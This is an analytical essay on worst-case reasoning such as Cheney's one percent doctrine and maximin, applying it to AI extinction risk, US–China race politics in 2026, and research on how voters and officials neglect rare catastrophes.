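The military operation in the example cost a fixed $300 billion. Real operations are less predictable, and precautions can cause disasters of their own. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein makes this complaint about the precautionary principle, a family of rules that favour acting against possible harms before there is proof. He writes that the principle, if applied to every risk, "forbids all courses of action, including inaction".

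Suppose the operation has a 2% chance of starting a wider war that would cost $2,000 billion. The terrorist attack and the war both pass the 1% test, so Cheney's rule requires an official who applies it to the attack to order the operation, and one who applies it to the war to refuse.

Waldron's example is the invasion of Iraq. He suggests that most people who sincerely thought Saddam Hussein might have weapons of mass destruction would have put the chance at perhaps one in three or one in five, far more than the doctrine requires. Iraq had no such weapons. The war killed tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqis and, by Waldron's account, left the United States unable to use its army against the next 1% threat.

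In *Cheney's One Percent Doctrine*, the mathematician John Allen Paulos (2006) imagines a young man in a bar who shoots a stranger for staring at him, reasoning that there is at least a 1% chance the stranger will shoot first. The stranger could follow the same rule, and would have a better reason to once the young man reached for his gun. Two governments that each treat a small chance of aggression as a certainty can likewise make aggression more likely.

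Defenders of worst-case reasoning can reply that officials should compare the worst outcomes of every option, including the precaution. This rule, called maximin, removes the contradiction in the example. Once the operation can lead to a loss of $2,300 billion, it has the worst possible outcome of any option, so maximin recommends the detectors. But the answer now depends on how bad a war someone has imagined. Unless officials are allowed to consider how likely an outcome is, anyone who opposes a precaution can defeat it by describing a terrible enough side effect.

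### Acting without finding out

Waldron also objects that the doctrine makes investigation pointless. Intelligence agencies normally try to find out whether a threat is real because the answer affects what the government should do. If a 1% chance and a 90% chance call for the same response, agencies have no reason to work out which is correct.

The example shows how much this can waste. Suppose an investigation could establish for certain whether an attack was coming. There is a 1% chance that it would find one, in which case the government would spend $300 billion on preventing it, and a 99% chance that it would find nothing and the government could save its money. The expected loss with an investigation is

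0.01 × $300 billion = $3 billion

compared with $8 billion for installing the detectors straight away. The investigation is therefore worth up to $5 billion. Officials who treated the attack as certain would expect it only to confirm what they had already assumed, and would pay nothing.

According to Waldron, something similar happened in 2003, when American authorities suspected that al-Qaeda was hiding the coordinates of targets in the pixels of digital images. Soldiers filled Grand Central Station in New York at various times that year, but almost nothing came of the suspicion. Waldron objects that a government with no test for ranking its fears has to respond to all of them.

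Cheney's side can argue that there is sometimes too little time to investigate. If al-Qaeda might have had a bomb within weeks, a year-long investigation would have been useless. Sunstein agrees that people can die while officials wait for better information, as happened early in the coronavirus pandemic. But urgency is a reason to act on the available evidence, which may indicate a low probability. The doctrine also gives officials a reason to keep investigating, because evidence that the chance was below 1% would free them from the rule. In practice, though, they may never get such evidence, because it is very hard to show that a secret weapons programme is that unlikely.

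### Terrorism and climate change

If the US government had followed the one percent doctrine consistently, it would also have had to treat catastrophic climate change as a certainty. Bertram (2008) points out in *The one per cent doctrine* that it did not, although even the most determined sceptic must have put the chance that humans were warming the planet above one percent. Sunstein (2007) notes in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change* that by 2007 the Iraq war had already cost the United States more than the country expected the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change to cost.

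Sunstein attributes the difference mainly to the habits covered in earlier sections. After 11 September, Americans could easily picture a terrorist attack, were outraged at the people responsible and gave little weight to probability. Climate change had no comparable image or villain, and most of the benefits of preventing it lay in the future. He predicted that Americans would support expensive climate measures only if they came to see the costs as acceptably low, or if new information, perhaps from a memorable incident, persuaded them that they had much to gain fairly soon.

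Inconsistent use does not prove that a rule is wrong. Cheney's critics could instead conclude that the government should have applied the doctrine to climate change too. But no government could apply it to everything. Paulos observes that the number of threats that somebody might think have a 1% chance is huge. Sunstein imagines a society facing ten or more catastrophic hazards of unknown probability, along with other serious hazards that it knows are likely. If the society paid to eliminate even one of the catastrophic hazards, it might have nothing left to deal with a very bad hazard that had a 90% chance of happening. The doctrine gives officials no way to choose which threats to apply it to, so they may pick whichever catastrophe comes to mind most easily.

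### The case for a costly response to 1%

A 1% chance of disaster may still deserve governments' attention. In *Going Cheney on climate*, published in the Cayman Compass, the columnist Thomas Friedman argues that Cheney's instinct was right for the climate. When a problem has even a 1% chance of happening and would be irreversible and potentially catastrophic, he writes, "I buy insurance."

Insurance is a good model, but Cheney proposed something different. A homeowner who thinks there is a 1% chance of a fire may happily pay somewhat more than 1% of the house's value to insure it, while one who treated the fire as certain, as Cheney's doctrine would require, would be willing to pay almost the whole value. Friedman also argues that if climate change turned out to be a hoax after America had acted on it, the country would still have cleaner air and depend less on foreign oil. This makes his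 position closer to Gardiner's, since the country would lose relatively little by taking precautions.

The economist Gernot Wagner argues in *When dealing with global warming, the size of the risk matters* that Cheney was wrong to equate 1% with certainty, and would have been equally wrong to call it "basically zero". For example, an asteroid ten kilometres across hits Earth only once every 50 to 100 million years, but he thinks governments should spend the $2 billion to $3 billion needed to test a way of deflecting one, because an impact could end civilisation.

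The doctrine can also make officials do too little. A 0.5% chance of extinction falls below Cheney's threshold, but its expected loss is 40 million lives. That expected loss is enough to justify heavy spending without treating extinction as certain, provided that officials believe the estimate and have a precaution that works.

### Whether the chance of AI extinction is unknown

Officials who doubt the estimates might turn to maximin. Economists have objected that only someone with an unlimited dislike of risk would choose by the worst outcome alone. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes the chooser knows the probabilities, which maximin's defenders deny. He offers AI as a possible example, asking whether the chance of "horrific harm" within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering.

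Some economists deny that a probability can ever be unknown. Milton Friedman argued that people's choices always imply one. A government that rejects a safety law, for example, implicitly assigns a probability to the danger. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors behave around cars and strangers, but this does not make the dogs' estimates reliable. Similarly, a government's choice may reveal the probability it is assuming without showing whether that assumption is sensible.

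Sunstein thinks complete ignorance is rare in regulation because experts can usually narrow the range of probabilities, but they have barely narrowed it for AI. He describes a range from 1% to 99% as close to complete ignorance, and experts' estimates of AI extinction risk cover an even wider range. An official who finds every estimate in that range equally credible comes close to meeting Gardiner's first condition, but one who trusts the Forecasting Research Institute's median does not.

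The condition about what a government gives up is harder to meet. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst outcomes of AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. Yet he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting for more information would be imprudent, and he names AI among the cases. Strong measures need not eliminate the danger. As with the port detectors, a government might greatly improve the worst outcome without giving up too much, then stop before the next improvement became ruinous.

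### Trump's answer

On 10 September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, reporters asked Donald Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied (Mason, 2026, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*). He worried that the United States would be "put in a very bad position" if it did not win at AI, and estimated that it led China by about a year.

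Trump went further the following Monday, the day he wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. He phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who put him on speakerphone on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026) reports that Trump told Huang that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". He said that critics of AI were helping those who did not want it to succeed, who might be "political people" or China. Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026) adds that he attacked Dario Amodei for calling for slower development.

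Trump's answer appears to be worst-case reasoning about China. He described a bad outcome, gave no probability for it and treated it as decisive, even though he believed his country was comfortably ahead. Exame's *'Meu foco é vencer a China'* (2026) presents his answer as ranking any safety risk below the race. But someone who minimised expected loss and put the chance of extinction at zero would give the same answer, because the race would be the only remaining danger.

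Trump's later remarks fit the second reading better. He promised that robots "will not be taking over", a confident forecast that distrust of extinction forecasts alone would not justify. He may have rounded a small chance down to zero, or he may have distrusted the people giving the warnings, whose motives he questioned. Vice-president JD Vance was also suspicious of them, and said he found it a "bit weird" that AI companies were begging the government to regulate them.

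Other politicians drew different conclusions from the same warnings. Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, reports that laboratory staff, American lawmakers and the European Union called for limits that week. Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge scenariul extincției provocate de AI* describes two bills in Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to suspend work on very advanced AI until the federal government set safety rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, announced a milder bill in July that would create a framework for regulating how companies deploy advanced models.

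### Losing control or losing the race

A supporter of the Sanders–Casar bill could defend it with the one percent doctrine: if there is a 1% chance that companies will lose control of a superintelligent system and everyone will die, the government must act as if this were certain and stop the companies. Trump could use the same reasoning to refuse a pause if there is a 1% chance that it would let China dominate the world. Many people would accept that both chances are at least 1%, so the doctrine requires the United States both to stop and to carry on.

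Maximin favors an American pause over racing only if the pause would make extinction impossible. Extinction is worse than Chinese domination because it is permanent, whereas domination might eventually end. But if Chinese companies continued during a pause, they might lose control of their own systems, and Americans would die along with everyone else. Extinction would then be the worst outcome of both pausing and racing, and maximin would give no reason to prefer either.

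An official can break the tie by dismissing one of the dangers as unrealistic, as Gardiner's version of the rule allows. Trump dismissed extinction, which left only the danger of losing the race with China. A supporter of a pause could dismiss Chinese domination, perhaps by arguing that China's government would not want uncontrollable AI either. Each would be judging probability before applying a rule that is supposed to work without such judgments. Sunstein notices the same puzzle in Gardiner's argument, because anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic must know something about how likely it is.

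The choice depends on how much a pause would change each chance. On expected loss, and leaving aside the other benefits of AI, pausing is better if

(fall in chance of extinction) × (loss from extinction) > (rise in chance of rival's victory) × (loss from rival's victory)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American pause in AI development would raise the chance of a Chinese victory from 10% to 40% but cut the chance of extinction only from 5% to 4%, because China would continue. Pausing would be better only if extinction were more than 30 times as bad as a Chinese victory. Many people would say it is, but this argument assumes that a pause would lower the chance of extinction. If China were less careful than the United States, a pause might raise the chances of both outcomes, and would then be worse no matter how bad extinction is relative to a Chinese victory.

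A joint pause changes the calculation. Suppose it cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 2% and, allowing for cheating, raised the chance of a Chinese victory only from 10% to 12%. It would then be worthwhile if extinction were more than two-thirds as bad as a Chinese victory. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and signed a letter calling for slower development, argues for diplomacy on similar grounds. According to Exame, he thinks the whole world would feel the harm if one country pressed ahead alone.

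Some measures would reduce one danger without increasing the other. A week before Trump's answer, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of systematically extracting knowledge from American models. Preventing this would protect the American lead and might give American companies more time to test their systems. They already had some time by Trump's estimate. If the United States was a year ahead, it could lose three months by slowing down and still lead by about nine, provided China did not speed up.

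## Present harms against possible future ones

An official can believe that AI might end humanity and still spend the week on deepfakes, job losses and online fraud. Victims of those harms write to their member of parliament, but there are no such letters about extinction because it has not harmed anyone yet.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit, then rose in late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers also tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The researchers work for organisations that want more public pressure for AI regulation,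 so they had no obvious reason to understate the effect of messages about extinction. But the results of such a test depend on how well each message is written.

### Numbers, rival worries and dates

Psychic numbing is the weakening of emotional response as the number of potential victims grows. Paul Slovic, the psychologist most associated with the idea, tested it in 1997 with David Fetherstonhaugh and others. They asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk, so participants were treating a life in the larger group as worth roughly a tenth as much.

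Participants seem to have cared partly about the share of people saved, which makes the result hard to apply to extinction. Preventing extinction would save 100% of the people at risk, so someone who judged by shares should find it very attractive.

In a related 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic paid people $5 for completing a survey, then invited them to give some of it to charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38. Those who read statistics about hunger affecting millions gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. But when Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 with 1,004 people and hypothetical donations, identifying the victim made no difference.

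The psychologist Elke Weber proposed a different limit, a "finite pool of worry", which implies that becoming more anxious about one danger should make people less anxious about others. Weber and colleagues found signs of this among farmers in the Argentine Pampas, who worried less about one kind of risk, such as the weather or national politics, as they worried more about another.

In a harder test, Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again during the pandemic in June 2020, and found little sign that COVID-19 had reduced their concern about climate change. Weber and others later found that people had paid less attention to climate change during the pandemic but had not worried about it less. Ministers' attention may likewise be more limited than their capacity for worry.

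People may also give less weight to a harm because it is further in the future. In 1994, Maureen Cropper and colleagues reported surveys of 3,000 American households about programmes that would save lives at different dates. The median respondent considered saving one person today as good as saving six people in 25 years, or 45 in 100 years. Shane Frederick later showed that these answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question, and that respondents show little preference for present lives under some wordings.

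A 5% chance of extinction in 25 years means an expected loss of 400 million lives. Even the steep discount rate in Cropper's surveys, which divides that by six, leaves the equivalent of about 67 million deaths today. No government that believed this figure would ignore it. The date is also disputed, and Hubinger's warning concerned the next decade, which is within the working life of most civil servants.

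All these mechanisms can produce the same neglect, but a researcher could tell them apart by changing one detail of a briefing at a time.

| Mechanism | Change to the briefing | Expected effect on concern |
|---|---|---|
| Psychic numbing | Potential deaths rise from 8 million to 8 billion | Hardly any |
| Limited worry | The briefing adds news of an unrelated danger, such as a war | Concern about AI falls |
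| Preference for the near term | The possible disaster moves from 2100 to 2030 | Concern about AI rises sharply |

### How bad people think extinction would be

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the larger gap was between peace and the war with survivors, but he thought the gap between the two wars was much larger, because only extinction ends humanity's future.

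Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference between the first and second or between the second and third was greater. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between the second and third.

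Other groups answered altered versions of the question. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of humans. In another, it made people sterile without killing them. The third included a reminder that survivors could rebuild and have a long future. In the last, survivors' descendants would have a future without war, crime or depression. The table shows what share of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

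| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% |

All the increases were statistically significant except the one for sterility in the United States. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and tend to overlook the long term. The reminder did not change the number of deaths, so numbing cannot explain its effect.

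The majority's original answer makes sense if only the living count. With eight billion people alive, the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and extinction kills 1.6 billion more, so the first difference is greater. But the reminder roughly doubled the share who disagreed, which suggests that many participants had not considered later generations. Participants' responses to the promise of a very good future are weaker evidence of neglect, because the promise changed the facts, which can reasonably change people's judgment.

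The researchers also recruited 71 people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause. Of those who saw the original version and gave the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad. This may be one reason that people who devote themselves to the subject and the officials who hear from them misunderstand each other. But it does not explain why governments would do little, because someone who thinks that killing 80% of humanity is nearly as bad as killing everyone still has reason to spend heavily to prevent either.

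In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans in 2022 whether reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society, and 62.7% agreed. In a separate survey, 251 Americans ranked it against seven other issues. On average it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. An official who asks voters only whether extinction matters will therefore get a misleading picture of how they rank it against other problems.

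The 2022 respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction within a century was 5%, but the median chance they required before making it the top priority was 30%. In a later experiment, some participants first considered a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This lowered the median chance of extinction they required from 20% to 9.5%, presumably because it made the scale of extinction clearer. But they then divided limited resources between extinction and everyday issues much as other participants did. A 10-to-15-minute lesson in multiplying probabilities by losses did not change priorities either.

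These results make it doubtful that making the numbers vivid or teaching people the arithmetic would reorder their priorities. Coleman and colleagues suggest that many people may think relieving present suffering matters more than protecting humanity's future. That is a moral view, and an official who shares it isn't necessarily biased.

### Wiener's tragedy of the uncommons

In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) uses psychology and politics to explain why societies neglect rare global disasters. In a "tragedy of the commons", people overuse a shared resource, such as a fishery, but they can learn from the damage and agree on rules. Wiener argues that this learning fails for disasters that are too rare or too final. He blames the lack of remembered examples, numbing at the thought of mass death, and "underdeterrence".

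Underdeterrence is a failure of the law that can occur even when everyone understands the danger. The threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful only if it could lose the suit and pay the damages. No AI company could compensate the world for billions of deaths, and after extinction there would be no court to sue in. The usual legal incentives for caution are therefore weakest for the most severe harms.

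Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about such risks, the reverse of the pattern for dangers that people remember vividly. The evidence on likelihood does not clearly support him. The median American estimate, 5%, is close to the 6% that Coleman and colleagues cite from a survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk. Experts and the public differ more on priorities, since many experts would make preventing extinction the top priority at much lower probabilities than the public requires.

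He also thinks the best argument for precaution is the impossibility of learning from experience. He considers uncertainty a weaker argument, since governments are uncertain about many things that they can safely try and then correct. But much like Sunstein, he wants governments to check whether a precaution creates catastrophic risks of its own.

### The claim that extinction warnings distract

Some critics believe that future harms already get too much of officials' attention. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the claim out as an argument:

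1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to aim laws at future systems.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

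The conclusion follows, so critics of the argument have to reject a premise. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the growth in investment, and for much of the growth in worry. They also point to California, where governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. As for the second premise, they argue that attention to one danger need not come at another's expense, because the same regulation can help with both. They concede that there are some trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data, for example, may do little to prevent extinction. (One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.)

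Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, defends the claim. He compares AI executives to the tobacco companies, which delayed regulation by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives delay it by talking about the end of civilisation, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and the companies look like the only ones able to control their products. His main political example is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, who in September 2023 repeated the wording of the extinction statement and praised voluntary rules designed by American companies. He adds that she later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

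That sequence is suggestive, but it does not show that the extinction warning caused the later change. Companies also told European politicians that regulation would reduce growth, and that argument alone could explain the weakening. If executives intended the warnings to prevent regulation, they took a large risk. By September 2026, American legislators were citing the same danger to support a bill that would suspend work on very advanced AI.

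Extinction warnings could distract from AI's present harms even if everyone involved is sincere. Ministries have limited staff and parliaments have limited time, so the warnings might take up hours that would otherwise have gone to present harms. It is doubtful that the hours would come from there, because a government may hire new people to work on extinction or move them from subjects that have nothing to do with AI.

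### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether extinction warnings distract ordinary citizens from AI's present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they report three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

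The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts. One set presented AI as a catastrophic threat, another covered its immediate harms, and the last covered its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

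Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely that outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The table shows how reading the catastrophic headlines changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
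| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The catastrophic headlines did make readers think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Only one result suggests that they also distracted readers from immediate harms. In Study 2, people who read them thought immediate harms would matter less, though the difference narrowly missed significance after the correction. It did not recur in Study 3, which was larger. The published figures imply that Study 3 could have missed a fall of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, but probably not a much bigger one.

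People in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and thought AI more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which fits Schubert's finding that people rarely see extinction as uniquely bad. Concern about catastrophe rose, but concern about bias, misinformation and lost jobs did not fall, which is evidence against the idea that people have a limited amount of worry to divide among risks.

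Participants in the experiments read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas the distraction claim is about years of news coverage. They could also rate every danger highly without giving anything up.

A minister who spends an afternoon at a summit on extinction cannot spend it on a bill about deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments are evidence against extinction warnings distracting individuals from present harms, but do not settle how the warnings affect political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. To find out, researchers would have to compare staffing, hearings and spending, for example, before and after a prominent warning. A fall in the time spent on present harms would support the claim that warnings distract officials, particularly if the same officials had moved to work on extinction.

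### Officials who preferred the present

Paul Scully, then Britain's technology minister, answered the extinction statement a week after its publication. According to The Independent's *AI has potential to create ‘dystopia or utopia’, minister says*, he told a technology conference in June 2023 that anyone who talked only about a "Terminator-style scenario" would "miss out on all of the good" that AI was already doing. His examples were medical research and climate change.

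Scully's remark resembles the distraction claim, but he was worried about losing present benefits and did not mention present harms in that passage. He accepted that a dystopia was possible if governments got AI wrong. He was also speaking at an industry conference, where a minister has good reason to sound enthusiastic whatever he thinks about extinction. His government hosted the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety five months later, so his remark is a poor guide to how the government spent its time.

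According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, including cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The committee also said catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. Its position is hard to describe as numbing, because it had compared the dangers and put the likelier ones first.

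The organisers of the Paris summit in February 2025 went further than Scully. The Bletchley Park summit had focused on safety, but President Macron's government widened the agenda and invited about 100 countries. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet describe banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". They complain that the summit played down "exaggerated anxieties", sidelined the scientists behind an international report on AI safety, and did not follow up on companies' earlier safety promises.

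Campos and Touzet write as critics who wanted the summit to keep its focus on safety. They also call it a successful fundraiser, at which France announced $112 billion of investment. That may explain the banners, since a government seeking investors would not want to remind them of extinction risk in its main hall. In both Paris and Scully's speech, officials' main competing concern was economic opportunity. That concern could draw their attention away from people harmed by biased or abusive AI systems as easily as from people worried about extinction.

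### Why a politician might neglect prevention

A politician who understands a danger may still neglect it because voters don't reward prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for evidence of this in voting, spending and natural disaster damage records from about 3,000 American counties, covering the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time, allowing for the national mood in each election, to estimate how federal spending affected the vote for the president's party.

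Voters rewarded spending on relief, mostly payments to people after a disaster, but on average did not respond to spending on preparedness, such as flood defences. When the researchers left out each election in turn, the estimated effect of preparedness spending on the vote was slightly negative four times and almost exactly zero once, and was never statistically significant.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total. In an average year from 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent $3.05 billion on relief and $195 million on preparedness, while disasters did $16.5 billion of damage. For each dollar it spent on relief, it spent 28 cents on preparedness before the 1988 election but only 1 cent before the 2004 election, or 5 cents including fire department grants, which were mostly aimed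 at terrorism.

The researchers offer several possible reasons for voters' behaviour. Families can see a relief cheque but not a flood that a levee prevented. The levee may also not be needed until years later, when another president is in office. A president seeking re-election therefore has reason to prefer relief, even if he knows that preparedness saves more and feels the full horror of a disaster.

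The incentive to invest in prevention looks even weaker for extinction, because if a safety law fails, there is no later election at which to punish the government. But a politician cannot plan to neglect extinction and then win votes through relief, since relief requires survivors. Taxpayers also hardly notice the price of a levee, while the cost of strict AI rules would fall heavily on a few rich companies that can lobby against them. Finally, the study is limited to American presidents and familiar disasters, with records good enough to estimate what prevention is worth, and nobody has an estimate like the $15 figure for AI safety.

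Voters may also value prevention more than those elections suggest. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Sarah Anderson and colleagues (2022), who found that legislators typically assume the opposite. If this is right, some politicians neglect preparedness because they misread the public, and would gain votes by supporting it. According to WashU (2021), Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino found that people oppose preparedness because they are poorly informed about its advantages over relief, not because they lack personal experience of disasters. Both findings suggest that a government could win support for prevention by explaining it. But Healy and Malhotra measured votes, and what people favour in principle may not decide how they vote.

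Incentives and numbing should lead ministers to behave differently when electoral pressure is off. A minister who neglects extinction risk only because prevention wins no votes should become more active after deciding not to stand again, and should sound more worried in a private briefing than on television. A minister who feels little at the thought of eight billion deaths should behave much the same before and after that decision, and in private and in public.

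## Whether politicians and civil servants share these biases

Most of the experiments behind these theories tested students, homeowners and online volunteers. Officials might judge better than these groups because they have advisers, practice and careers that can suffer from bad judgment, or they might judge worse because politics attracts confident people and leaves them little time to think. In the past decade or so, researchers have tested politicians, aid officials and military officers directly, but few of these tests concern probability neglect or availability.

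### Politicians and aid officials

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared them with people outside politics. The politicians were at least as prone to the usual errors. They were more inclined to persist with a failing course because of what they had already invested in it, and to favor whichever policy the researchers presented as the existing one. This preference for existing policy could make a parliament slow to pass an AI licensing law, or slow to repeal one it already had, even if the evidence changed.

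The politicians' willingness to take risks also depended on wording. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this effect, known as framing, in 1981 with a problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most people who are told that one programme will save 200 for certain prefer it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they are told instead that 400 will certainly die under the first programme, most prefer the gamble, although the outcomes are the same.

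In *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, Sheffer and Loewen (2019) gave a version of this problem to 440 local politicians in the United States and found that they were susceptible to framing effects too. Politicians who wanted to run again took more risks when reminded of democratic accountability, while the others did not. Electoral pressure therefore doesn't always make politicians cautious. A minister who sees an AI safety law as a certain loss of economic growth may be tempted to gamble that no catastrophe will happen, and an approaching election could strengthen that temptation.

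Unelected officials show the same effect. Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri tested staff at the World Bank and at Britain's Department for International Development. In the World Bank's version of the disease problem, about three-quarters of staff chose the certain option when it was described as saving lives, and about a third chose it when it was described as losing them. Staff also read a table of figures less accurately when it concerned the minimum wage than when it concerned a skin cream, and their mistakes tended to favor their political views. AI risk isn't yet as partisan as the minimum wage, but it could become so. In another experiment, discussion with colleagues seemed to reduce some of the biases.

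The most relevant study of politicians, *In "A League of Their Own?"* (Vis and Stolwijk, 2022), compares 211 councillors from larger Dutch towns with 260 students on tests of availability and representativeness (judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype). The two groups' results were largely similar, and neither political experience nor expertise reduced the councillors' biases.

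One of the tests described a woman called Vera. Of the 186 councillors who answered, 72% thought she was more likely to be both a bank employee and an active feminist than to be one or the other. That is impossible, because anyone who fits both descriptions also fits each one. The same mistake could make a detailed story about how AI kills everyone seem more likely than AI killing everyone by any means.

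Councillors did not make this mistake in another test. Some estimated the chance that their town would make national headlines in the next year, and others the chance that it would do so because of a terrorist attack on King's Day, a public holiday. A car attack on the royal family had killed several people on the same holiday in 2009, so the example should have come to mind easily. Councillors asked about an attack still gave a much lower chance than those asked about headlines in general, which is correct.

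A third result is ambiguous. Councillors thought an earthquake in the province of Groningen was more likely than a natural disaster in the eastern half of the country, which the researchers took to include Groningen. The difference was only just significant. Gas extraction causes most of Groningen's earthquakes, so a well-informed councillor might not have counted them as natural disasters.

The experiment also tested whether councillors neglect the size of a problem. One group heard that 23 people were causing a nuisance in their town, and another heard that 53 were. The two groups rated the problem about equally important, at 4.88 and 4.75 on a six-point scale, and set aside similar budgets. But when the researchers asked directly, the councillors agreed that a larger number deserved a larger budget. They seem to have been unable to judge whether 23 or 53 was a lot until they could compare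 the two. A minister given a single estimate of deaths from an AI disaster could have the same difficulty.

Dutch councillors spend only two or three days a week on council work, and about a fifth of those invited completed the survey. But their answers to the disease problem were similar to those of Dutch members of parliament, which is some reason to think the results extend to national politicians.

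### Numbers, words and overconfidence

National security officials often have to act on disputed probabilities, so they may be a better comparison than councillors for ministers dealing with AI. KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) describes the estimates Barack Obama received before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. The CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 60%, while other analysts settled on 40%. Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation".

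Splitting the difference between expert estimates is tolerable when they are close. For AI extinction, the midpoint between LeCun's figure of effectively zero and Yampolskiy's 99.9% is about 50%, ten times the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. An official who took "experts disagree" to mean a 50% chance would be far more alarmed than the typical expert.

Many agencies avoid numerical probabilities altogether. The US Defense Intelligence Agency told analysts in a 2015 memorandum that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages". The usual justification is that a percentage looks more scientific than it is, so it could persuade decision-makers to take risks or discourage them from asking for more information. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested these fears on 407 national security professionals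 and 3,017 online volunteers, giving some people probabilities in numbers and others in words.

The results contradicted the justification. People who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather information first. On this evidence, a minister who reads that the chance of extinction is 5% should be more willing to commission research than one who reads that extinction is a serious possibility. It is less clear which AI policy the number would discourage, because officials disagree about whether slowing or continuing development is the risky action.

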